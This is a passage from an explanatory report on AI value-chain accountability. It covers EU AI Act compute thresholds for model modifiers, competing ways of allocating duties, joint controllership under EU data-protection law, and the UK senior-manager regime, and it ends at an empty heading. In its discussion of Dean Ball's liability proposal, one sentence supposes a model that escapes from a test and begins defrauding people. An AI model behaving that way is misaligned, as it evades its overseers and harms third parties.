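Under the AI Act's recitals, a firm can fine-tune a general-purpose model into a new one, but the articles do not state when that firm becomes the new model's provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published in July, treat a downstream modifier as the provider only if its change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced models. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modifier used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

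For many language models, the guidelines allow firms to estimate training compute with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, measured in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. Suppose the US laboratory trained its 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. The specialist firm then fine-tunes it on 1 billion tokens of hiring records.

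| Training | Tokens | Compute | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 100% |
| Specialist firm's fine-tuning | 1 billion | 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 0.007% |
| Point at which the firm would reach one third | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 33.3% |

The number of parameters is the same in every row, so the share depends only on the number of tokens. To reach the threshold, the specialist firm would need a third as much text as the laboratory used to build the model. If each job application came to 1,000 tokens, a billion tokens would be a million applications and 5 trillion would be five billion, far more than any firm adapting a model for recruitment will use.

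The Commission used a share rather than a fixed amount because training a large model on a given set of records takes more compute than training a small one. A fixed limit would therefore treat the same adaptation differently depending on the model's size. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*, an earlier draft set a fixed limit of about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The specialist firm could have reached that with about 7 billion tokens. The final limit for this model is roughly 700 times as high. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and describes it as "primarily forward-looking".

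The modifier may not know how much compute the original model took. The documentation that a laboratory must prepare for authorities includes its computing resources, but the European Commission's own summary does not mention them among the things that it must tell firms that build on the model. The guidelines therefore contain fallback figures for a modifier that neither knows the original compute nor can estimate it:

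- If the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is one third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.
- If it does not, the threshold is one third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²².

The laboratory's model used less than 10²⁵ FLOP, so the lower fallback threshold would apply unless the Commission has designated the model as having systemic risk. The specialist firm would reach that threshold with about 79 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion, and its 1 billion tokens are far below either limit. The fallback will usually be stricter than the true threshold, because most models in each group used more compute than the group's minimum. Modifiers therefore have a reason to ask for the original model's training compute.

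Even a firm that crosses the threshold takes over only part of the laboratory's work. Its technical documentation need only cover the modification, and its copyright policy and public summary of training content only the data it added. A firm based outside the EU must normally also appoint a representative in the EU. The relief is much smaller if the original model has systemic risk, because the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The firm must then notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

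The European Commission will base its own enforcement on the guidelines, but it states that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The guidelines also differ in emphasis from the Commission's published answers to common questions. In the guidelines, one third is an indication of whether a significant change has occurred. In the answers, the Commission treats it as the test itself, and tells firms that they become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third. A firm that reads only the answers will conclude that it is safe below one third, but the guidelines make this less certain, because a small amount of training that greatly changed a model's capabilities would still seem to meet the underlying test.

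There is no firm evidence that the Commission revised the guidelines in July 2026. Mayer Brown dates them to 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another. But it describes the same 10²³ criterion as the text the Commission issued on 18 July 2025, so the July date may just have the wrong year. A revision remains possible, since LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that a review of compute thresholds was among the Commission's priorities for the year, citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex. If the Commission raised the 10²⁵ threshold, the fallback figure for models with systemic risk would rise with it.

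### Changes that nobody has to document

The high threshold leaves a gap in the records. A laboratory must keep its model's documentation up to date, including after its own changes, whatever their size. The one-third threshold applies only to downstream firms, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains. A downstream firm that makes a change below the threshold is not the model's provider, and the laboratory, which had no part in the change, may not know about it. So nobody clearly has to update the model's documentation. The Canadian company could receive an accurate description of the laboratory's model without learning how the hiring records altered it.

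For a high-risk system, the product's provider has to fill the gap. The Canadian company must document and test its finished recruitment tool, which contains the fine-tuned model, and it can use its written agreement with the specialist firm to demand the details. This is a good solution, perhaps better than a second set of model documents, because testing the tool on real applications will reveal more about hiring than a general description of the model. The gap remains for products that are not high-risk. If another company put the same fine-tuned model into a general writing assistant, neither it nor the specialist firm would have to record at the model level what the fine-tuning had done.

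Changes below the threshold may still be worth documenting, although the Commission could also answer that they are too small. It expects a modification that uses a third of the original compute to change a model significantly, but a smaller one may do so too, because compute measures how much training a firm did, not what the model learned from it. The specialist firm's modification, which used 0.007%, might be harmless, or it might be why the tool ranks older applicants lower.

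Part of the gap may close when a firm fine-tunes a model through a laboratory's online service. The European Commission would decide case by case who had modified the model, and it considers control of the model's weights (the stored values of its parameters) a factor that may be important. If the laboratory keeps the weights on its own servers, an authority might treat the laboratory as the modifier. The change would then count as part of the same model, and the laboratory would have to document it.

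### Avoiding a trigger

Firms can also arrange their work so that a role never passes to them. Lawyers sometimes call conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion "avoision", and a rule based on compute allows plenty of it. Without training the model, a firm can give it new instructions, connect it to a database or let it use other software. The product may then behave very differently, even though the firm has used no compute for modification.

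A firm that wants to train a model can use distillation, which means training a new, usually smaller model on another model's answers. The guidelines do not require the firm to count the compute used to train the original. If training the new model takes less than 10²³ FLOP, the Commission's criterion suggests that it is not a general-purpose model, unless it proves unusually capable. Two firms could also fine-tune the same model in turn, each using a quarter of the original compute. The guidelines contain no explicit rule for adding their shares, even though the total would exceed a third of the original compute.

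Companies can avoid obligations for AI systems in similar ways. A retailer can leave the vendor's name on the product, make changes through the vendor's settings page, and describe the AI's output as preparation for a human decision. A provider can also conclude that its own system qualifies for an exception to the high-risk category. National authorities can challenge that conclusion under Article 80, but someone has to bring the system to their attention first.

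If the retailer uses tested settings because retraining would make it a provider, it has chosen the safer method, as the lawmakers would want. A firm that avoids the model rule may also still fall under the system rule. Schnurr counts new tools and revised instructions among the changes that can alter a system's risk, so a customer that made such changes to a high-risk recruitment tool after the sale could become its provider without training anything.

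The specialist firm, however, may fall outside both rules. It used far too little compute to become the model's provider. It also finished its work before the Canadian company put the tool on the market, and Article 25(1) applies only to systems already on the market or in service. If the firm had retrained the tool for the German employer a month after the sale, using the same records and producing the same rankings, it could have become the provider of a high-risk system.

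## The case for assigning duties by control and knowledge

In the recruitment case, the AI Act requires more of the Irish importer than of the specialist firm that retrained the model. Critics of fixed roles think it should require more of the specialist firm. They would first ask which firm could have prevented the harm and which knew enough to try.

On the upstream view, the laboratory that trains a model should have more of the duties, because its mistakes reach every product built on the model. On the downstream view, the duties belong with the firms that adapt and use the model, because only they know what it will be used for. Supporters of shared control would divide the duties according to what each firm can change.

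### The upstream view: correct the model once

Only the laboratory decides what data its model is first trained on, how that training proceeds and which safeguards to add before release. If the model has learned to rate older people as less capable, every product that uses it may do the same, whether the product sorts job applications or drafts references. The laboratory could correct the fault once, sparing hundreds of product makers from each having to discover it and work around it.

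The Swiss lawyer Fabian Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, cites risk-management standards that Anthony Barrett and colleagues published at Berkeley in 2023. They argued that only developers can meaningfully apply many of the controls on a general-purpose model, such as dealing with behaviour that emerges unexpectedly. Teichmann gives the example of a model that sometimes repeats personal data from its training set. The developer can retrain the model or filter its answers, while a company that accesses the model over the internet may never notice the problem.

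The upstream view had some success during the drafting of the AI Act, when lawmakers added duties for model developers that the Commission's proposal had lacked. In 2021, Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised the proposal's reliance on product-safety law and, in Teichmann's account, anticipated how heavily product makers would depend on documents from model developers. These added duties mostly concern documents, though, and a supporter of the upstream view would probably also want the laboratory to test for unfair treatment of older people.

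The case for assigning duties to the laboratory is weakest on knowledge. Teichmann thinks a developer can foresee general risks, such as people using its model to produce disinformation or malicious software, but that an employer should foresee discrimination in its own hiring. Supporters of upstream duties can reply that some discrimination is a general risk too. The laboratory can test for it without having heard of the recruitment tool, by giving its model pairs of descriptions that differ only in a person's age and comparing the answers. But a good result would not prove much about hiring. Wang and colleagues argue that tests of general capabilities are often only weakly related to how a model performs a real task, and in this case the specialist firm has retrained the model since the laboratory tested it.

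A laboratory can also give up control deliberately by publishing its model's weights, so that anyone can run and change a copy. Teichmann sees this as a reason to relax some of the laboratory's duties, because it can no longer correct the copies. But the laboratory controlled the decision to publish. If publishing always reduced its duties, the laboratory would have a reason to publish the models that were most expensive to make safe.

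### The downstream view: regulate the use

The same model can rank job applicants, write children's stories and draft legal documents. Wang and colleagues point out that these uses raise different worries, such as whether a story suits a child's age or whether a lawyer's software keeps clients' secrets. The uses share only the model's technical features, such as its size and training compute, which are poor guides to harm. Rules for the model itself therefore tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Wang and colleagues want regulators to focus on particular uses and their effects. They also want regulators to examine everything that contributes to the risk of a given use, including parts that involve no AI, so they don't conclude that developers should be free of duties.

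The United Kingdom comes close to the downstream view in practice. According to Teichmann, the government chose to rely on existing regulators and laws rather than put statutory duties on model developers. A British employer that sorts applications with AI must comply with the Equality Act, whoever made the tool. This gives the employer a strong reason to test what it buys, but a small employer may have no way to test it and little power to demand changes.

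In the United States, Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed protecting the developers of advanced models from some lawsuits. Ball, a policy researcher, was responding to proposals such as California's SB 1047, a bill that did not become law. He objected to using negligence suits against developers to police what their customers do. His scheme would work as follows:

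1. A legislature sets up a public commission, which licenses private standards bodies that are independent of the industry.
2. A developer can choose to join one of these bodies, which certifies that it meets the body's safety and security standards and audits it once a year.
3. In return, the developer gains protection from tort claims, or lawsuits for compensation, over harm that others cause by misusing its models.
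4. The developer loses the protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the body withdraws it because the developer broke the rules.

Ball compares AI with electricity and the telephone. People defrauded in a mass telephone scam can't sue the phone company, but a power company can be liable when its badly maintained line starts a fire. He also argues that negligence law works badly for a technology this general, because liability depends on which harms a firm could reasonably foresee. Nearly everything people do requires intelligence, so a developer could foresee nearly any misuse of an intelligent machine and might be liable for all of it.

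The comparison with the telephone is limited because a laboratory's training affects every answer its model gives, while a phone company doesn't influence what callers say. Ball partly allows for this, since his protection covers misuse by others but not the developer's own failures, such as a model that escapes from a test and begins defrauding people. He also lists possible safeguards that he thinks only developers could take the lead on, including checking training data for security flaws, monitoring for illicit requests and giving the government models to test before release. Developers would take precautions to a certified standard and customers would answer for misuse, so his position doesn't place all responsibility downstream.

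A certified developer would have less reason to exceed the required standard, so the scheme would depend heavily on the standards bodies. Ball wants several of them to compete, which could keep costs down but could also attract developers to the most lenient one. As a safeguard, he would have the commission audit the bodies and give it the power to revoke their licences.

The scheme would make little difference to the recruitment case, even if the employer were American. Ball designed it mainly for physical injury and the loss of property or data. Claims under civil-rights law would remain possible unless lawmakers extended both the standards and the protection to cover bias. An employer that uses a hiring tool to hire people is also not obviously misusing it.

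### Sharing duties by actual control

*Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), by Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, is an influential account of how firms in AI value chains depend on one another. As Reed and colleagues summarise it, data flows tie the firms together, and large cloud companies sell ready-made, general AI capabilities that other organisations build into more specialised products.

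On this account, the parties may still work together after the sale. When the German employer submits an application, the Canadian company's software might send it to the fine-tuned model on a cloud company's computers and receive a score back. The supplier of a lift loses most of its control once the lift is in a customer's building, but a firm that runs a model as an online service can change it, monitor it or switch it off. A law that assigns duties only by who made the product or whose name is on it could miss this continuing control.

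Reed and colleagues would therefore allocate responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. They cite Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that we can coherently hold a party accountable only if it has knowledge and control at the same time. No firm has both for the whole recruitment tool. But the specialist firm knew which hiring records it was using and could have chosen others, and the employer knew it had stopped the reviews and could have restarted them. Sharing duties lets us hold each firm responsible for the part it understood and could change.

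Reed and colleagues would still leave primary responsibility with the user of the AI. Microsoft, which funded their research, might welcome that because it sells AI models and cloud services, though the proposal would also give suppliers more responsibility.

Teichmann offers four principles for dividing the duties:

- **Control.** The more a firm controls how an AI system is designed or works, the more it should do to prevent harm. The laboratory controls the original training, and the employer controls whether a recruiter reads the rejections.
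- **Foreseeability.** A firm should guard against the harms that it can reasonably expect at its own stage.
- **Benefit.** A firm that profits from AI should bear a matching share of the burden, much as a polluter should pay for pollution. If a bank saves money by automating credit decisions, it should spend some of the savings on checking them.
- **Capability.** A duty should go to a firm with the skill, resources and technical access to carry it out.

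Teichmann uses these principles to justify and interpret the AI Act's roles, not to replace them. If it is unclear whether a laboratory or a fine-tuner should correct a fault, he would ask which of them controls that aspect of the model and can deal with it. In the recruitment case, someone would first have to find out where the fault came from. The test points to the specialist firm if the fault came from the hiring records, and to the laboratory if it was already in the model.

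He expects that dividing duties this way would give no firm a task it can't perform and let none avoid responsibility by blaming the others. That seems too optimistic, because the principles can conflict and he doesn't rank them. A firm's benefit from a tool can be a reason to give it a duty even when its lack of capability is a reason not to. The Irish importer profits from the tool but has no control over the ranking, little chance of foreseeing a fault in it and no ability to correct one. A large employer might gain more from the tool than any other firm and understand it least.

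There is also little evidence about who controls what in practice. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that researchers have done relatively little to document the relationships between the organisations in these chains.

### Joint control in EU data-protection law

European judges have already divided responsibility this way in two cases about Facebook. EU data-protection law puts most duties on the "controller", the party that decides why and how to process personal data. Several parties can be joint controllers.

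Wirtschaftsakademie, a German education company, ran a page on Facebook. Facebook stored cookies on visitors' devices and gave the company free, anonymous statistics about the visitors. In November 2011 the data-protection authority of the state of Schleswig-Holstein ordered the company to deactivate the page, because neither the company nor Facebook had told visitors that Facebook was collecting their data. The company argued that it had no control over Facebook's processing and that the authority should have acted against Facebook instead.

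*The administrator of a fan page on Facebook is jointly responsible* (2018), a press release on a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, explains why a company that ran a fan page was a controller jointly with Facebook Ireland. The company could define its target audience and ask for statistics on visitors' ages, occupations and shopping habits, so it helped to decide the purposes and means of the data processing. Using Facebook's platform did not excuse the company, even though Facebook had set the conditions and would not negotiate them.

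The judges added that joint responsibility need not be equal. According to TELFA, a network of law firms, they accepted that the parties may take part at different stages and to different degrees, so each party's level of responsibility depends on the circumstances of the case.

A year later the same court set a clearer limit in a case about Fashion ID, a German online clothing shop that had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The button apparently sent visitors' data to Facebook even if they didn't click on it or have a Facebook account, and a consumer association sued. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The operator of a website that features a Facebook ‘Like’ button* (2019), the shop could be a joint controller of the collection of the data and their transmission to Facebook, but not of what Facebook did with them afterwards. The shop had to tell visitors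 about those two steps, and any consent it needed covered only them. Arthur Cox's *The Perils of Plug-ins for Website Operators* explains that a party is not a joint controller of steps that come before or after the ones it helped to determine.

In the reasoning quoted by De Hert and Bouchagiar (2021) in *Fashion ID and Decisively Influencing Facebook Plugins*, the court found that the shop was fully aware that the button collected data. The shop had a "decisive influence" because the data would not have been sent without the button, and it gained publicity in return. The court thus relied on three of Teichmann's four principles: knowledge of what would happen, control and benefit. It relied less on capability, since the shop could not control which data a visitor's browser sent.

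De Hert and Bouchagiar consider decisive influence a wise limit on earlier rulings, which required only that a party influence the processing for its own purposes. On its own, however, this limit may not exclude many firms in an AI value chain. If a firm has decisive influence whenever something would not have happened without that firm, nearly every firm in the recruitment case qualifies, including the importer. Limiting responsibility by stage is stricter than requiring decisive influence.

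For the recruitment tool, that limit would make the laboratory responsible for the original training and the release, and the specialist firm for the hiring records and the retraining. The Canadian company would be responsible for the tool's design, tests and instructions, the importer for bringing it into the EU, and the employer for how it used the tool. A laboratory that published its weights would be responsible for publishing them, but not for every later use of a copy.

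The comparison works best for separate acts. Sending data to Facebook is separate from analysing them, just as choosing records is separate from dropping a review. But an unfair score may result from the original training and the hiring records together, which makes it much harder to divide responsibility for the score between the two stages.

### Three answers to the recruitment case

The three approaches often lead to the same conclusion that somebody has failed, but to different conclusions about who. The table shows which firms to look to first under each approach, depending on what went wrong.

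| What went wrong | Upstream | Downstream | Shared control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's model already rated older people lower | Laboratory | Canadian company and employer, for using it without adequate tests | Laboratory for the fault; Canadian company for missing it |
| The hiring records favoured younger people | Laboratory, or the specialist firm if retraining makes it a developer | Specialist firm and Canadian company | Specialist firm for the records; Canadian company for missing the fault |
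| The employer dropped the recruiter's review | Nobody, unless the model was also at fault | Employer | Employer; perhaps also the Canadian company, if it could have made the review harder to skip |

The hiring records are a problem for the upstream view, whose main argument is that only the developer can change a model's training. Here the specialist firm changed it, and the laboratory never saw the records. A supporter could count the specialist firm as a second developer. But the firm is also downstream of the laboratory, so the two views would then agree about the firm, and both would give it more duties than the AI Act does.

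Even if the laboratory improved its model at great expense, an employer that had dropped its review of the tool's output could still rely on the tool's mistakes. But if the model itself is at fault, making the employer responsible requires it to catch a problem that many other employers must also catch.

Shared control fits each row better, but only because the table gives the cause. An inspector who saw only the rejections would not know which row applied. The upstream and downstream views are cruder, but with either one the inspector would know where to begin.

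The importer doesn't appear in the table, since it neither trains the model nor uses the tool. Shared control could still give it duties, because it knew it was selling a hiring tool, it profited, and this copy would not have reached the employer without it. Under the reasoning in Fashion ID, it might be responsible for the sale but not for the training or the use. Those duties would be similar to the document checks that the AI Act already requires.

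### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Under a well-known argument in the economics of law, the duty falls on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. The argument is associated with the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi and his book *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). If a €20,000 precaution by one firm would prevent the same harm as a €100,000 precaution by another, society saves €80,000 by having the first firm act, regardless of who deserves the blame.

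In an AI value chain, the answer depends on how many firms would have to repeat the precaution. Suppose any one of three measures would prevent the unfair rejections for a year. The laboratory could correct its model for €3 million, the maker of a recruitment tool could test and correct it for €100,000, or an employer could pay €20,000 for human review. The figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on their exact size.

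| Who acts | One tool, one employer | One tool, 40 employers | 60 tools, 40 employers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | €3 million | €3 million | €3 million |
| Every tool maker | €100,000 | €100,000 | €6 million |
| Every employer | €20,000 | €800,000 | €48 million |
| **Cheapest** | **Employer** | **Tool maker** | **Laboratory** |

The upstream view is stronger for faults that spread widely, because the laboratory pays for its correction once, while the cost of the other measures rises with the number of tools or employers. When a use is rare or unusual, the downstream view is better, since it would be wasteful for a laboratory to study a job that only one customer needs done.

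The measures are rarely such good substitutes, though. If the hiring records caused the problem, the laboratory could spend €3 million and prevent nothing. A recruiter's review can catch mistakes whatever their source, but only if the recruiter pays attention. Reed and colleagues warn that people assigned to review an AI's recommendations may eventually approve them without scrutiny. The cheapest workable plan may need two firms, such as a tool maker that tests for unfair patterns and an employer that checks individual cases.

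Shared control can assign each of these tasks to the firm that can do it most cheaply, so it is the best of the three on this test if everyone knows the costs, but usually nobody knows them all. Each firm knows its own costs better than a regulator does and has a reason to exaggerate them. Working out who should act also costs money, and one advantage of fixed roles is that they can require useful precautions without a search for the cause.

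Lawsuits may also fail to hold the least-cost avoider liable, because claimants tend to sue a defendant that can pay, which may not be the firm that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up sold mainly to Western customers. It used models from Alibaba, a large Chinese company, and Anthropic, an American developer. Ball thinks that if a business using Manus harmed somebody, Anthropic would be the easiest firm to sue, however small its part in the harm.

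The argument also leaves out fairness. If detecting the bias would cost the Canadian company less than better records would cost the specialist firm, the Canadian company would bear the whole duty, even though the specialist firm chose the biased records. The calculation does not include Teichmann's principle of benefit. Many people would accept that result for a minor fault but not for carelessness with other people's job applications.

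### Uncertainty and blame-shifting

One objection to shared control is that it brings back the problem fixed roles were meant to solve. If a firm's duties depend on its influence, the firm may not know what they are until a court has ruled on that influence, and until then it can claim that another firm had more influence.

Ecommerce Europe (2020), a trade body for online sellers, objected to assigning data protection roles separately for each processing activity. A company that handles data on another firm's instructions could then be a controller for some activities and a joint controller for others. The trade body wanted one role for the processing as a whole, which would also have reduced paperwork for its members.

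The Facebook page case strengthens the objection. More than six and a half years passed between the authority's order and the judgment that the company was a joint controller, and the European judges still left the dispute itself for the German courts to decide. An AI developer might replace its model many times in that period.

But the case also offers a good answer to the worry about blame, because making two firms responsible gave the authority two it could pursue. Wirtschaftsakademie tried to shift responsibility elsewhere and failed. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the German authority could use its powers against the company or against Facebook Ireland, and could act against the company without first asking the Irish authority to act.

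Later law makes it even harder to shift blame. ADVANT Beiten's *Responsibility of the administrator of a Facebook fan page* notes that joint controllers must make an agreement dividing their responsibilities. They are also jointly and severally liable, according to Mondaq's *CJEU*, so an injured person can claim the full amount from either, much as in product liability. Lawmakers could write similar rules for AI.

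An agreement is a weaker answer to the uncertainty. It is useful between firms of similar size, but a company with a Facebook page has to accept Facebook's terms or do without the page. A small employer could be in the same position with a large AI supplier. It would share responsibility for a tool it could not change, and could only choose whether to use it.

Shared control therefore seems safer as an addition to fixed roles than as a substitute. The Canadian company and the German employer would keep their present duties, which they can look up in advance. The law could add a duty for the specialist firm to check the records it chooses for retraining. That firm would know, without a court ruling, that it controlled those records. Control would be less certain where two firms had shaped the same output. In those cases, the law could make both answer to the authority and let them divide the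 responsibility between themselves.

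## The case for a named accountable officer: the senior-manager regime in finance

The AI Act assigns its duties to firms. If the German employer drops its recruiter's review, an authority will be able to fine the company, but the Act does not make any particular manager answerable for the decision. Several people may have contributed to it, so the problem of many hands arises again within a single firm.

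British financial law goes further by requiring banks, insurers and most other financial firms to decide in advance which senior people answer for which parts of the business. Two regulators run this system, called the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the safety of banks and insurers.

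The argument for naming people is partly about incentives. Shareholders bear the cost of a fine on a bank, often after the managers involved have left. A named manager knows before anything goes wrong that their own money and career are at stake. Naming people also makes a firm work out who is in charge of what, which is useful even if nobody is punished.

### How the regime works

The British government rescued several large banks in 2008, but few of the people who had run them faced any penalty. At HBOS, one of the worst failures, the regulator fined only one former executive, Peter Cummings, who had to pay £500,000 in 2012. A parliamentary commission on banking standards reported the following year that senior bankers had escaped accountability by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Regulators already approved people for senior posts, but firms didn't have to record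 clearly what each person was responsible for.

Parliament legislated in 2013, and the new regime began for banks in March 2016. It reached insurers in 2018 and most other financial firms in 2019. It works as follows:

1. The regulators define a set of senior management functions, such as chief executive and chief risk officer. A firm needs a regulator's approval before it appoints anyone to one of them.
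2. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which describes the areas that person answers for. Larger firms also draw up a map that shows how the statements fit together.
3. The regulators list certain prescribed responsibilities, such as the firm's defences against financial crime, and the firm must give each of these to a senior manager.
4. Senior managers must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches of the rules in their areas.
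5. For less senior staff who could do serious harm, the firm itself must certify every year that they are fit for their jobs.

The regime covers AI automatically, although it was not designed for it. TLT, a law firm, points out that one or more senior managers must have overall responsibility for every activity of a firm, and that this includes any use of AI in that activity. If the employer in the recruitment case were a British bank, a senior manager would already be accountable for the hiring tool, even without knowing about it.

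### Who has to prove what

According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, regulators can act against a senior manager on two grounds. The first is the manager's duty to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. The second is the conduct rules, which require the manager to take reasonable steps to ensure that the area is under effective control and complies with regulation.

The regulator bears the burden of proof. Under the first route, it must show that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the relevant part of the business at the time, and that the manager did not take reasonable steps. The statement of responsibilities should settle the second point, which was often the hardest to prove before 2016.

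The 2013 law would have reversed the burden of proof on the third point. A manager would have been guilty of misconduct if a breach occurred in their area, unless they could satisfy the regulator that they had taken reasonable steps. The Treasury announced in October 2015 that it would drop this rule before it took effect, and Parliament replaced it in 2016. The government was about to extend the regime to tens of thousands of firms, many of them tiny, and thought a presumption of guilt would be disproportionate for them. Critics of the rule had also called it unfair, questioned whether it was compatible with human rights, and warned that it would put good candidates off senior jobs. Others saw the change as a concession to the banks.

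Who bears the burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing. Suppose the manager says the hiring tool was tested on older applicants, but the bank has no record of it. If the burden were reversed, the missing record would count against the manager. Under the current rules, it is mainly a problem for the regulator, though a manager who kept no records of an important test may struggle to persuade anyone that they took reasonable steps.

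### TSB and its supplier

The case of Carlos Abarca shows how far a named officer must answer for a supplier's work. Abarca was the chief information officer of TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, and the PRA fined him £81,620 in April 2023. The chain of suppliers was much like an AI value chain, although the case did not involve AI. The following account comes from the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023).

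TSB had once belonged to Lloyds and still ran on Lloyds' computers. After the Spanish bank Sabadell made its takeover bid in 2015, TSB decided to move to a new platform. SABIS, Sabadell's IT business, would design, build and run it. Abarca had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company before he joined TSB. SABIS relied on 85 other suppliers, 11 of them doing critical or important work, and TSB had no contracts with them for that work.

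Abarca's statement of responsibilities covered the bank's IT and the design and management of the move. He and another senior manager divided responsibility for meeting the PRA's outsourcing rules, and his share included the relationship with SABIS. TSB's risk register also listed him as the owner of the risk that the move would cause instability and poor results for customers.

By October 2017, TSB had already moved a few services, including cash machines and its mobile app, and had trouble with each group it moved. A report to the board that month raised the concern that the bank still couldn't understand its exposure to SABIS's work, including the work of the other suppliers. SABIS accepted that TSB might not see enough of those risks, but TSB never formally reassessed whether SABIS could do the job.

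The last checks took place within about two weeks.

| April 2018 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 April | SABIS asked its critical suppliers to confirm that they were ready |
| 5 April | SABIS wrote to Abarca that it was comfortable, although some tests were unfinished and one of four critical suppliers had not replied |
| 10 April | The last supplier replied; the board met to decide whether to give up its fallback, a copy of the Lloyds platform |
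| 17 April | SABIS completed its remaining tests; Abarca attested that SABIS was prepared and that its confirmation "can be relied upon" |
| 18 April | The board considered a 972-page memo recommending the move |
| 20–22 April | TSB moved to the new platform, and online, mobile, telephone and branch services failed |

All but one of the confirmations mentioned tasks or tests still unfinished. Abarca knew this but did not ask for updated ones. SABIS's letter was in an electronic data room but not in the board's papers, so the directors relied on one paragraph from Abarca. The failures affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to fully resolve them.

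The direct causes were mostly faults in configuration, capacity and coding. The PRA fined Abarca because he had relied too heavily on SABIS's assurance, had not found out whether SABIS was checking its own suppliers properly, and had not ensured that SABIS was reassessed after the earlier problems. The PRA did not expect him to have found the technical faults himself. Supplier contracts that met the rules were not enough, because in the PRA's view senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities".

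The PRA concluded that Abarca's failings contributed significantly to the disruption. The rule, like the AI Act's fixed duties, concerns the steps a person takes, so the PRA did not have to prove that a better letter would have prevented the failure.

For the fine, the PRA took 15% of Abarca's income in the previous tax year:

£777,357 × 15% ≈ £116,600

The PRA then cut Abarca's fine by 30% because he settled early, which left him paying about a tenth of a year's income. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. According to the Bank of England, the two regulators had already fined TSB £48.65 million, almost 600 times his fine. Because Abarca settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's view of what was reasonable.

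A bank that buys the Canadian recruitment tool could be in a similar position. If the Canadian company wrote that it expected the tool to treat older applicants fairly, a careful manager would ask which tests it had finished, whether the bank could see the results, and what the specialist firm had confirmed about its hiring records. A manager can ask these questions without understanding how a language model works. Getting answers may be harder. SABIS belonged to the same group as TSB and built TSB's platform, while a laboratory that sells one model to thousands of customers has much less reason to reply to a single bank.

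### A separate officer for AI?

The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA asked in an October 2022 discussion paper how the regime should deal with AI. Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI* describes three options the FCA consulted on. The regulators could create a prescribed responsibility for AI and have each firm give it to a senior manager. They could add AI to the statements of responsibilities of existing managers. Or they could leave the roles unchanged and publish guidance on what counts as reasonable steps for AI.

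A dedicated AI officer would give a regulator one person to question, and that person could build up expertise. But a bank may use AI to hire staff, approve loans, detect fraud and answer customers. The head of lending decides whether to use a credit model and what happens to the people it rejects. If an AI officer were accountable for the model, the head of lending could treat its mistakes as the officer's responsibility. Separate officers, like the importer and the authorised representative, might also each rely on another to check the supplier.

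According to *FS2/23*, the Bank of England's summary of the responses, respondents mostly opposed new requirements and considered firms' existing governance and the SM&CR sufficient for the risks of AI. Many of them were firms that would have borne the new duty, so their opposition is not very surprising, but the argument about divided responsibility is still a good one.

The regulators kept to the existing rules. At a House of Commons Treasury Committee hearing in late 2025, the FCA again described its approach as technology-neutral and based on principles and outcomes (BCLP, *AI Regulation in Financial Services*). In January 2026 the Committee criticised the regulators' approach as "wait and see". It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer-protection rules apply to AI, and on what level of assurance senior managers need if they are to answer for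 harm that AI causes. Davidson (2026) reported that month, in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers*, that lawyers were asking for much the same thing.

The FCA agreed in March to share examples of good and poor practice, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). This was less than the Committee had asked for, because examples may not show a firm where the minimum standard lies.

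The Mills Review, which came out in July, examined how AI might change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. Sheldon Mills, an executive director of the FCA, led the study. Its seven recommendations include monitoring the shift to autonomous models and adapting the regulatory framework to it. Another is to "secure and adapt" the perimeter, the boundary between the activities the FCA regulates and those it doesn't. The FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, responded that relying on the senior-manager regime and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, had been critical to keeping pace with AI.

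Mills seemed less sure that the existing tools would be enough. PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026) describes an interview in which he said the FCA would need greater authority and called on the government to examine whether financial rules should cover the use of models such as ChatGPT and Claude. By October the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, was telling the Treasury Committee that the priority was to use existing powers fully, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

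### What the FCA now expects of senior managers

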